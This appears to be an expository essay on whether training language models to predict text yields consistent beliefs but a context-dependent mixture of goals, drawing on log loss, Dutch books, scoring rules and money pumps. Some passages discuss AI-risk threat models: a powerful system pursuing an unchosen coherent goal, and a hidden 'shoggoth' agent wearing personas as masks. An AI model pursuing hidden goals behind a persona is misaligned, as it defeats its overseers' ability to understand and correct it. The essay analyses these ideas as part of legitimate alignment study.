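# Consistent beliefs and inconsistent goals in models trained to predict text

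## Two kinds of coherence and the argument that prediction separates them

A large language model is a neural network that takes the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build it mainly by predictive training, in which they adjust the network's numerical weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous quantity of existing text. People wrote most of that text. They lived in the same world, where water has one boiling point, but they wanted different things.

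One argument holds that learning to predict text should push a model towards a single consistent picture of the world, because the people who wrote the text share that world. It also holds that the goals that show in the model's output should remain a mixture that shifts with the text it is given, because those people do not share goals. If that is right, the word "coherent", when applied to AI systems, covers two properties that training treats differently: consistency of beliefs and consistency of goals. The argument has some force, but it needs more premises than it first appears to, including one about how far people agree on what matters.

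### What predictive training rewards

The penalty in predictive training is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token given 1/100 has a loss of more than six and a half. The essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* gives a real example. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned 83.4% probability to Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, so the loss on that answer is about a quarter of a bit.

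Sometimes the same opening continues differently in different documents. A network then achieves the lowest average loss by matching its probabilities to the frequencies. If 70% of the documents continue one way, the best probability for that continuation is 0.7, and a network that is certain of it does worse. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that, with enough representative text, the network's probabilities approach those of the human authors taken together.

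A persona is the author or character whose text the model is continuing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it by what persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these persist, inferring them makes the speaker's next sentence easier to predict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

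Kang and colleagues write the result as a mixture. Let *c* be the context, *u* the next utterance and *z* the hidden state of the author:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The right probability for *u* is an average of how likely each possible author of the text so far would be to continue with *u*, with more weight given to the likelier authors. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a letter to a local newspaper about a new bypass has an opening that is 60% likely to be by a commuter and 40% likely to be by an angler. Commuters go on to support the road 90% of the time and anglers 20%. The right probability for support is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If the writer then mentions a fishing licence, the angler's weight rises and the probability of support falls towards 0.2. A conditional mixture is a weighted set of personas' views or goals, with weights that depend on the context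 in this way.

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further, on dialogues and with rewards for helpful answers, to produce a chat model that acts as an assistant. Kang and colleagues compared base and chat models in seven open-weight pairs. The base models assigned about as much probability to human replies in a conversation as to their own, as one would expect if both came from nearly the same distribution. The chat models assigned much more probability to their own replies than to human ones.

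Chat training can also add preferences that training on prediction did not produce. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide between an exercise about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The chat model continued the user's line with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the text, the base model from which the chat model was trained typically gave each outcome about half the probability. A preference found in a chat model may therefore be no evidence about the effects of training on prediction.

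### Consistent beliefs and consistent preferences

Epistemic coherence is consistency among beliefs. Beliefs are coherent if they could all be true in one possible world. Credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions between 0 and 1, are coherent if they fit one probability distribution over possible worlds. Practical coherence is consistency among preferences, which means that choices in different situations fit one stable ranking of outcomes. Separate theorems establish a penalty for each kind of incoherence.

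Either kind of coherence can fail without the other. Suppose a woman sets her alarm for a train at 9:10 but arranges breakfast with a friend because she firmly believes the same train leaves at 9:40. Her preferences are consistent, since she wants to catch the train throughout, but her beliefs about when it leaves can't both be true. Now suppose a man in a restaurant knows what is on the menu, and would swap the fish for the steak, the steak for the risotto, and the risotto for the fish. His beliefs are consistent, but no ranking of the three dishes fits his choices.

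Choices can vary with the circumstances and still be consistent. Someone who drinks coffee in the morning and wine in the evening can have a single ranking that takes the time of day into account. It is harder to say what counts as a change of circumstances for a language model, because changing the writer's name at the head of a letter can reverse the model's choice between building a road and leaving the river alone. If "the commuter gets to support the road" is a different outcome from "the angler gets to support the road", almost any behaviour fits some ranking. To claim that a model's goals are inconsistent, one therefore has to define outcomes without reference to whose text it is.

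### Where a model's beliefs would show

A person's beliefs show in what they say and do. Researchers can also look for a language model's beliefs in its internal activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) and in the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn token probabilities into credences. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every way of assenting, and divide by the total for assent and dissent. If assent gets 0.30, dissent 0.10 and evasive replies the rest, the credence is 0.75. The definition does not force the credences in a statement and its denial to add up to 1, so a model can fail this test of coherence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) questions the whole procedure, since the probabilities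 are assigned to tokens rather than to the propositions that credences are about. It also argues that a model's reports of its own confidence are unreliable, and that asking many times and counting the answers is somewhat more promising.

A model's confidence can differ depending on where it is measured. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the activations in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, just before it answered a multiple-choice question. The activations carried a confidence signal, and neither the model's stated confidence nor its token probabilities added anything appreciable to it. The paper interprets both as lossy versions of a richer internal signal. However, the signal in the activations reflected confidence more than correctness. It separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5.

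A model's actions can also fail to match the beliefs it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities models reported on medical diagnosis problems with the actions the models chose, and derived conditions under which the reports cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer beliefs from behaviour and find that this describes highly capable models usefully and weaker ones less well. The argument about prediction requires only this modest sense of "belief".

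The difference in coherence between beliefs and goals is interesting only if it appears when researchers look for both in the same place. In a base model's output, beliefs vary with the persona as freely as goals do. If given the first half of a flat-earth pamphlet, for example, the model will write the second half. A researcher who looked for beliefs in the activations and goals in the output could therefore easily find consistent beliefs and inconsistent goals, regardless of what training had done.

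### The argument and its two sources

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The authors of the training text live in one world, and much of what they write depends on how that world is.
2. A single store of facts therefore helps to predict all of them, and costs less than a separate store for each.
3. The authors' goals differ. To predict an author, a network need only infer whose goals apply, without adopting any.
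4. So predictive training favours unified beliefs and a conditional mixture of values.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game that illustrates the idea on a small scale. A user asks a dialogue model to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions before giving up and asking for the answer. The model names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well, because it had never settled on one. Every reply depends on facts such as how big an elephant is, whichever object the model eventually names, but the choice of object can stay open. In the argument, facts about the world correspond to the elephant's size, and goals correspond to the secret object.

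Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, contains a well-known statement of the claim that training corrects beliefs but not goals. Item 21 concerns optimisation in general, including natural selection. When a system has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training corrects the belief. But the choice of a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", where a fixpoint is a set of goals that an agent would keep after examining them. Evolution, for example, selected early humans strictly for reproductive fitness. Their descendants came to understand the world well enough to reach the Moon, but they use contraception, which shows that they did not adopt reproductive fitness as their goal.

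In item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training does not fix *which* goals a system ends up with. This does not imply that the goals will be inconsistent. A newborn's anatomy does not determine whether the child will speak Finnish or Tamil, yet children do not grow up speaking an ungrammatical blend of every language. Yudkowsky expects the system's eventual goals to be coherent, as the word "coherent" in his own phrase indicates. The danger he describes is a powerful system with a well-ordered goal that nobody picked, such as maximising paperclips. *AGI Ruin* therefore supports the argument's claim about beliefs, but not its claim that goals stay mixed.

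*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, comes close to arguing that prediction training makes a model's beliefs consistent but not its goals. It separates the predictor, which it calls a simulator, from the characters the predictor produces, which it calls simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a person taking an exam but don't fail the exam if the person does. Goals likewise belong to the characters. Human text records people pursuing incompatible goals, so a network that predicts it well must be able to continue text written in pursuit of any of them. But many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, serve nobody's goals, and predicting them well depends on knowing facts about the world.

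Taken strictly, however, *Simulators* describes a network without goals rather than one with inconsistent goals. Each character may have coherent preferences, and the choices look incoherent only when someone combines those of all the characters and treats them as one agent's. Shanahan and colleagues go further and deny the simulator beliefs as well as preferences, describing everything a dialogue model says as role play. But one of their own examples is hard to reconcile with treating beliefs and preferences alike, because it shows some ignorance that belongs to the network rather than to the character. A model whose training text ends before the 2022 football World Cup, playing a knowledgeable assistant, will name France as world champions. It would presumably give the same answer as a sports reporter or a Parisian waiter, because no persona can draw on a result that the weights do not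 contain.

There may also be an agent behind the characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system on which personas run. At the other, it is an alien creature, the "shoggoth", that wears a persona as a mask for its own reasons. They leave the question open for chat models. For base models the operating-system view is the usual one, and the argument depends on it, because a shoggoth could have a single stable ranking of outcomes no matter how many inconsistent masks it wore.

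### How much a shared answer saves

The argument that prediction unifies beliefs but leaves goals mixed has to rest on the claim that a model needs fewer resources to keep one store of facts than many. The mixture formula doesn't explain the difference, because the hidden author state in Kang and colleagues' equation includes beliefs, emotions and goals, and the equation averages over all of them alike.

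An illustration with invented numbers shows how far that goes. Suppose 1,000 authors each have an answer to 10,000 yes/no questions of fact, and a program has to record every answer. A separate list for each author takes one bit per answer, 10 million bits in all. Now suppose that the authors mostly agree, each departing from a common list on a random 5% of questions. The program can store the common list once, for 10,000 bits, and then record the exceptions. Marking which answers are exceptions costs, on average,

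−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits per answer,

so the total is about 2.9 million bits, less than a third of the original.

When the authors split evenly on a question of value, encoding their answers still takes a full bit per author, and a shared answer saves nothing. If 90% agree, it takes 0.47 bits per author. If 95% agree, it takes 0.286, exactly as much as the questions of fact. The arithmetic is the same for facts and values, so the asymmetry depends on how far people agree about values. They agree about many of them. Surely more of the authors think it wrong to torture a child than could name the year of the Battle of Lepanto.

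Disagreement can also have a pattern. Suppose the authors split evenly on all 10,000 value questions but fall into two camps, each with its own list of answers, and each author departs from their camp's list on 5% of the questions. The two lists take 20,000 bits and recording each author's camp takes 1,000 more. With the exceptions included, the total is again about 2.9 million bits. The values now compress as well as the facts did, but into two packages instead of one. This is a conditional mixture, and each package may be entirely consistent within itself. The example suggests a better version of the argument, which is that economy favours as many packages as there are camps, and that there are probably fewer camps about the boiling point of water than about what to do with rivers.

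A network does not store lists, and a large one may have enough spare capacity to store errors too. The calculation shows where a network could save capacity, but not whether training achieves those savings. The common list also contains the majority's answers, which may be wrong.

Minder and colleagues deliberately changed the amount of agreement in the training text. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents, all based on one written set of values, so that a single persona with stable values recurred across the whole range of subjects. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens with the ordinary log loss. When tested on moral dilemmas, models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the comparison models favoured learning and creativity. All the models had dialogue training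 before the test, which makes the result harder to interpret, but models given the same reflections only at the end of predictive training had the same dialogue training and did not shift. Training with log loss therefore seems to teach consistent values if the text contains them, though here the models learned them as one persona among many, attached to a special marker in the text.

### Text that contradicts itself

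Predictive training corrects the network against the text that came next, not directly against reality, so a model that puts its probability on the truth is penalized when the author was mistaken. *Simulators* makes the same point when it describes the target as realism, which includes predicting people's errors. Authors also don't all describe the same world, since some write novels, some lie, and some wrote in 1890.

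*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* concludes that the first half of the argument fails. The essay grants that networks contain implicit models of the world but calls them "a bunch of fragments", one for each sort of person the network can imitate, with abrupt switches between them. It argues that a network that can answer a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball in the Harry Potter novels, probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. A commenter replied that the answer, which came from GPT-3.5, did mention the Harry Potter universe. The reply seems fair, because a single consistent model of the world can include facts about how a ball behaves in a novel.

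Hofweber and colleagues offer the more careful objection. They argue that people ought to be consistent because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. A base model learns from text, which constantly contradicts itself. If the contradictions are frequent enough, a network that fits the text well may give both a statement and its denial a credence above 0.5, and this is not a defect by the standard of its training. They call base models arational, meaning that the norms of consistency do not apply to them. The norms do apply to a model that developers have trained further for truthfulness, because truth has become part of what its internal states are for.

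Much of this is compatible with the argument, which is about what training produces, not what a model ought to be. Hofweber and colleagues accept that building a picture of the world may be the most efficient way to learn the text, and that a true picture would probably help more than a false one. They disagree with the argument about whether contradictions in the text pass into the model's credences. They report companion experiments in which they trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text, and its probabilities appeared to track how inconsistent the text was.

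Log loss should produce this when nothing in the text shows who is speaking, because no predictor can then do better than match the frequencies. Ordinary text usually gives some sign of the speaker, even if only a letterhead or a turn of phrase. A network can use such signs to distinguish "the anglers say the river is dying" from "the river is dying", and the sentence about the anglers is true in the same world as everything else.

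## What Dutch books, scoring rules and money pumps each prove

Several theorems attach a penalty to incoherence, and writers on AI often cite them together. The theorems start from different assumptions and support different kinds of coherence. They were not developed with language models in mind, so we also need to ask whether predictive training contains anything like the penalty.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

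Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.6 that a river holds fewer trout than it did ten years ago, and 0.6 that it doesn't. She regards 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true, so she buys a ticket on each claim, spending £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20p however many trout there are. This guaranteed loss makes the two tickets together a Dutch book against her.

Frank Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book argument in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem in terms of betting quotients, the price of a bet divided by what it pays if it wins. If a set of quotients violates the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. The axioms are that no probability is negative, that a tautology has probability 1, and that the probability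 of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities when A and B can't both be true. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

Strictly, these theorems are about prices. Applying them to beliefs requires two more assumptions: that a person with credence *q* in a claim should accept either side of a bet at quotient *q*, and that bets acceptable one at a time are acceptable together. These assumptions involve only preferences about money, and use them only to measure credences. So Ana could correct her credences about the trout and still prefer steak to fish, risotto to steak and fish to risotto.

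The argument that beliefs are irrational if they expose someone to a sure loss has well-known weaknesses. Ana can refuse to bet. A bookmaker could also take the opposite side of each bet and give her a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". And according to the theorem, anyone whose credence in a logical truth is below 1 is open to a sure loss, even though 0.5 seems sensible for someone who has no idea whether a long formula is one.

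### Credences that are less accurate whatever happens

De Finetti had a second test of coherence, which needs no bets. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) describes both tests. Forecasts pass the first if, when they are used as prices, no finite set of contracts loses at least some fixed positive amount in every state of the world. They pass the second if no rival forecasts have a total Brier penalty that is lower by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. De Finetti proved that the same forecasts pass both.

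The Brier penalty is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsity as 0. If the river does hold fewer trout, Ana's penalty is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it doesn't, the two numbers swap and the total is again 0.52. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So those credences are more accurate than Ana's in every possible world, and she can work this out without checking the river.

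We can see why by plotting each pair of credences as a point on a square. The two possible worlds are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs, which add up to 1, form the straight line between them. Ana's point, (0.6, 0.6), lies off that line. The nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5), and moving there brings her closer to both corners.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same for a family of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a person can minimize their expected penalty only by announcing their real credence. If their real credence is 0.6, the expected Brier penalty for announcing 0.6 is 0.24, and announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, announcing 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is improper.

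Predd and colleagues showed two things about any continuous proper rule and any finite list of claims. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible world. For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every world. Their proof uses the picture of the square, with a different measure of distance for each rule. A later theorem by Pettigrew, Nielsen and Pruss still assumed continuity, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) looks for the weakest assumption that would be enough.

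The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that dominance of this kind justifies the probability axioms without appealing to betting. His argument assumes that credences are numbers, that inaccuracy is bad and that the scoring rule measures inaccuracy. It involves no prizes and no ranking of outcomes beyond the preference for accuracy, so it has less to do with goals than the other results people cite for coherence.

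### From claims to tokens

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and the theorem of Predd and colleagues covers it. If the river holds fewer trout, Ana's credence of 0.6 in that claim gives her a loss of −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. Her credence of 0.6 in the denial leaves only 0.4 for the truth, which adds −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits. Her total loss is 2.06 bits, whereas credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give exactly 2. So log loss, which developers use in predictive training, penalizes incoherent credences even when no one is betting.

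But training applies log loss to tokens, not to claims. Within one context, a network's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1 because the last step of the computation scales them to. Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives a probability for the whole document, so a language model's forecasts of text are coherent even before training. Incoherence can appear only when someone turns token probabilities into credences, as Hofweber and colleagues do when they compare assent with dissent.

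Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after the question "Does the river hold fewer trout than ten years ago?" and also 0.6 after "Does the river hold at least as many trout as ten years ago?" If these are credences, they are the same as Ana's. If they are forecasts of text, they concern two separate events, what one writer put after the first question and what another writer put after the second. Both writers, only one of them, or neither may have put "yes", so all four corners of the square are possible. The coherent forecasts therefore fill the whole square, including (0.6, 0.6). If both writers put "yes", (0.6, 0.6) has a lower Brier penalty than (0.5, 0.5), 0.32 against 0.50.

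So log loss scores tokens one context at a time and never scores one proposition across two wordings. It bears on the proposition only through text by writers who know the answer. If everyone who answers either question has counted the trout, then one question gets "yes" and the other "no", and the network with 0.6 and 0.6 has a total loss of 2.06 bits, when 0.5 and 0.5 would have given 2. A network that had learned the right answer would have a loss of almost zero. The more closely people's writing follows the facts, the more closely the loss on tokens resembles a scoring rule for claims. This is a more exact version of the first step of the argument from the shared world, and it shows how that step can fail. Where writers are guessing, or answering whatever the wording invites, the theorem gives no reason to expect the network's two answers to fit.

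### Theorems that begin with preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from the 1940s, takes probabilities as given and concerns preferences among lotteries. It has four conditions.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
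- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If a person's preferences violate a condition, the theorem implies only that no such function exists, not that the person will be worse off.

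Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not take probabilities as given. The options are acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts meet a set of conditions, which again include completeness and transitivity, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Savage uses preferences between prizes to define which of two events a person considers more probable. If someone would rather win £50 if it rains in Bergen tomorrow than £50 if it rains in Cairo, then rain in Bergen counts as more probable for that person. Under the theorem's conditions, exactly one set of numerical probabilities fits all such comparisons.

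### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that loses money for someone whose preferences form a cycle, a penalty that these two theorems don't provide. The man in the restaurant would swap fish for steak, steak for risotto and risotto for fish. If he starts with the fish and pays a penny for each swap, after three swaps he has the fish again and is three pennies poorer.

This can be stated as a small theorem. Let *a*(x, y) be the most he would pay to exchange dish x for dish y, which is negative if he would have to be paid. Suppose that no series of swaps that returns him to his original dish can take money from him. Then if *a*(x, y) and *a*(y, z) are both positive, *a*(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise he could lose money by going from x to y to z and back to x. The proof assumes that he has a price for every swap, and so can compare every pair of dishes. It also assumes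 that his prices don't change with time or with his earlier swaps, and that he cares about the dish he ends up with, not how he got it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is not a money pump, because the person wanted a trip to Paris.

The theorem rules out cyclic preferences, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has no view on how X compares with Z, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences.

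Violations of independence can cost money too. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a pair of choices on which most people violate independence. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, although this second choice is the first with a coin flip in front of it. In the adaptation, a switch selects the gamble and starts on the $1 million option. Someone with these preferences pays a penny before the flip to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands the right way, they face the first choice again and pay another penny to switch back to the certain million. They would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the coin landed. Nothing is wrong with their probabilities at any stage. However, someone who foresaw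 the second payment could refuse to make the first, so this pump also depends on a lack of foresight.

All these money pumps need an agent that carries its holdings from one trade to the next, and log loss involves no such agent. In predictive training, the next passage doesn't depend on what the network predicted for the last one. Suppose the network continues one document with a swap of fish for steak, another with steak for risotto and a third with risotto for fish. It loses no food or money by doing so, and if the writers described those swaps, predicting them gives the lowest loss. Choices in separate documents share no budget, unlike the answers to the two questions about trout, which depend on the same river. A single document could describe the whole sequence of trades, but the network would then do best by predicting what that particular diner did, including whether he noticed he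 was losing money.

### The charge of conflation

A natural complaint about the literature on coherence is that it uses theorems about beliefs (credences) to draw a conclusion about goals, namely that an advanced AI will have a stable utility function. Whether this complaint is fair depends on the text.

Savage's theorem assumes consistent preferences and derives both coherent credences and utilities from them. Anyone who doubts that a base model has consistent preferences therefore can't use the theorem to show that it has coherent beliefs.

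Philosophers who use Savage's theorem to defend the probability axioms usually assume that a person's real credences are the ones the theorem constructs from their preferences. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, rejects this assumption. Lyle Zynda had shown that an incoherent set of credences, combined with the same utilities by an unusual rule, fits the same preferences just as well. Credences also do more than guide choices. They explain why a friend is sad about a job she doesn't expect to get, and why a man grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that there is a stranger in his house. Christensen adds that a being could represent the world in degrees of confidence "without having utilities or preferences at all".

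Christensen's own version of the Dutch book concerns a "simple agent", who values only money and values each pound as much as the last. The restriction matters because in ordinary life winning one bet can change the value of another, as when someone who already has a roast duck has less use for a second. If a simple agent has a credence of 1/3 in a claim and 1/3 in its negation, those credences justify selling a £1 ticket on each for 33p. The agent then collects 66p and has to pay out £1 whether or not the claim is true. Christensen takes this loss to reveal beliefs that don't fit together, and he thinks the same beliefs would be defective in someone with more complicated values, or with none. He admits that the step from defective odds to defective beliefs rests on an intuition, though a plausible one. He therefore separates the coherence of beliefs from the coherence of preferences, and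 the being without preferences that he imagines is close to what *Simulators* takes a base model to be.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, defines coherence theorems as results about an agent's "beliefs or behavior" and lists four. Dutch book arguments concern credences. So does Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions (for instance, that the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference) can be translated into probabilities. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns policies for acting on observations. It shows that a policy no other policy beats amounts to starting with a prior probability distribution and updating it by Bayes's rule. But as Arbital states it, Wald's theorem takes "a quantitative utility function on outcomes" as given, so it derives the credences but assumes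 the utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does derive a utility function, but it includes no penalty for violating its axioms.

The Arbital entry predicts that a powerful AI will look as if it has both a consistent utility function and probabilistic beliefs. It bases both predictions on a list, rather than inferring consistent goals from consistent beliefs, but most items on the list support only the prediction about beliefs.

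Yudkowsky's essay has a better argument for utilities than the list suggests. He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If no single price per life fits Robert's decisions, he could save more lives with the same budget by moving money from one purchase to another. The argument also applies to goods that nobody has compared in advance. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades 1 orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. The argument is sound, apart from complications with large indivisible purchases, which Yudkowsky discusses. It derives consistent rates of exchange from little more than the wish to have more of each thing, but it requires all the trades to draw on the same budget or stock of fruit.

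The essay introduces probabilities only after this, as the numbers by which a sensible agent multiplies its utilities. Someone who gives heads 60% and tails 70% would trade an apple for 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. So this essay also reasons from preferences to beliefs, and it calls the two "a package deal". (In item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, by contrast, Yudkowsky separates them sharply.) The essay is weakest in its case for expected utility as a whole. Yudkowsky writes that the real argument, as far as he understands it, is Wald's theorem, which he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. But Wald's theorem assumes a utility function. Yudkowsky also concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is a proof.

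So none of the four infers practical coherence from epistemic coherence. A fair criticism of Arbital and Yudkowsky is that they count results about beliefs as support for a conclusion that is partly about goals.

### Preferences with gaps

Critics of coherence arguments in AI safety make the more damaging objection that no theorem shows an agent must either behave as if it maximised expected utility or be liable to choose something worse by its own standards. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about choosing something worse. Dutch books and Cox's theorem put no limits on preferences. Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money pumps, and the critics concentrate on the money pump argument for completeness.

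Completeness fails when someone has a gap between two options, meaning that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in a museum against a job in a school. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year would make her prefer the museum job. If she still can't rank them with the £100 added, she has a gap. Suppose she starts with the museum job and the extra £100. She may exchange it for the school job, since she doesn't prefer the one she has. For the same reason, she may then exchange the school job for the museum job without the £100. She ends up with the job she started with, at £100 a year less.

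The critics point out that nothing forced her to make both exchanges. She could follow a rule of refusing any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. The rule would stop her at the second exchange without requiring her to act against a preference, because she had none between the school job and the plain museum job. The proof that the rule always works assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can reason backwards from the later ones.

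One reply from defenders of coherence arguments is that the critics have found only an omitted assumption. Wald's theorem does show that agents with complete and transitive preferences risk a worse result if they fail to maximise expected utility, and plain-English summaries of theorems usually don't list every assumption. But completeness is more than a technicality for a base model, because the dispute is about whether its choices fit one stable ranking.

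Another reply uses money pumps to justify the missing assumptions, but neither kind of pump is enough. The first exploits cyclic preferences and is meant to establish transitivity, but it rules out only cycles. The second exploits an agent with a gap in its preferences, which has no grounds to object when someone steers it into trades that lose it money. The rule about rejected options blocks this second pump.

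A third reply is a challenge to describe something powerful that has gaps in its preferences and doesn't waste resources. A rock doesn't count, because it avoids money pumps only by having no preferences. One candidate is an agent that follows the rule and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. It can turn down bad trades without having a fixed exchange rate between apples and bananas.

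Some defenders answer that the rule makes the agent complete its preferences over time, and that if chance events are common, it would have to settle most of them in advance. The critics respond that if an agent ends up worse off because of an option it couldn't foresee, the cause is its limited foresight, which can also hurt agents with complete preferences. The critics seem to be right that incomplete preferences don't force an agent to lose money. But their agent has to remember what it has turned down, and that memory imposes some order on its choices even though its preferences are incomplete.

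### Pressure towards coherence

Even without a theorem, incoherent agents might not stay incoherent. Grace argues that they face pressure to change. She is replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence implies nothing about behaviour because every behaviour, even twitching on the ground, fits some ranking.

Grace accepts that such a ranking exists, but thinks the creature's actual preferences also matter. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. An observer could suppose the program likes that particular sequence. If it actually wants the user to have the gym and the money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it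 cares about, and its makers have a reason to fix it even if the program has none.

Grace describes three ways the pressure toward coherence could act. The agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may select for coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete it. Only the second is a serious candidate during predictive training, and there the process selects for low log loss, which doesn't depend on whether anyone's choices are consistent. The other two would have to operate later, on systems that act and keep the results. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, since the man in the restaurant approved of every swap. And if a system has nothing like preferences, the arguments don't obviously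 apply to it.

On another view, coherence is a requirement of long tasks rather than of minds. Building a bridge takes thousands of actions over several years, and a builder who moves the site every month will never finish. Any process that builds the bridge has to direct all those actions toward one result, whether or not it contains anything like a single set of goals. Companies want AI systems that can do long tasks, so they will train for this kind of coherence.

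Some who hold this view go further and expect a mind's goals to become consistent, because the parts of it that plan for the long term will gain control over the parts that don't. Sceptics answer that a mind's data and surroundings usually shape it more than its own plans do. They also point out that people who want to get things done look for money, training and influential friends, and seldom begin by reconciling all their desires.

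The view about tasks is persuasive as long as it is applied only to tasks. A contractor can spend three years building a bypass for one client and the next three restoring a river for another, pursuing each goal consistently without having a settled opinion about roads or rivers. Predicting text requires something similar of a network. To predict the last chapter of a detective novel, the network has to keep track of what the detective has wanted throughout the book, but the next document may be a letter from an angler who wants something else.

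## A small transformer that learns to tell true text from false

Log loss rewards a network for predicting false statements as well as true ones, so it isn't obvious how training on partly false text affects the network's beliefs. The network might store a separate set of facts for each kind of author, or it might store each fact once and track whether the current author is reliable. Researchers have built a transformer (the type of neural network behind most large language models) that works the second way and is small enough to analyze in detail.

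### Directions that separate true from false

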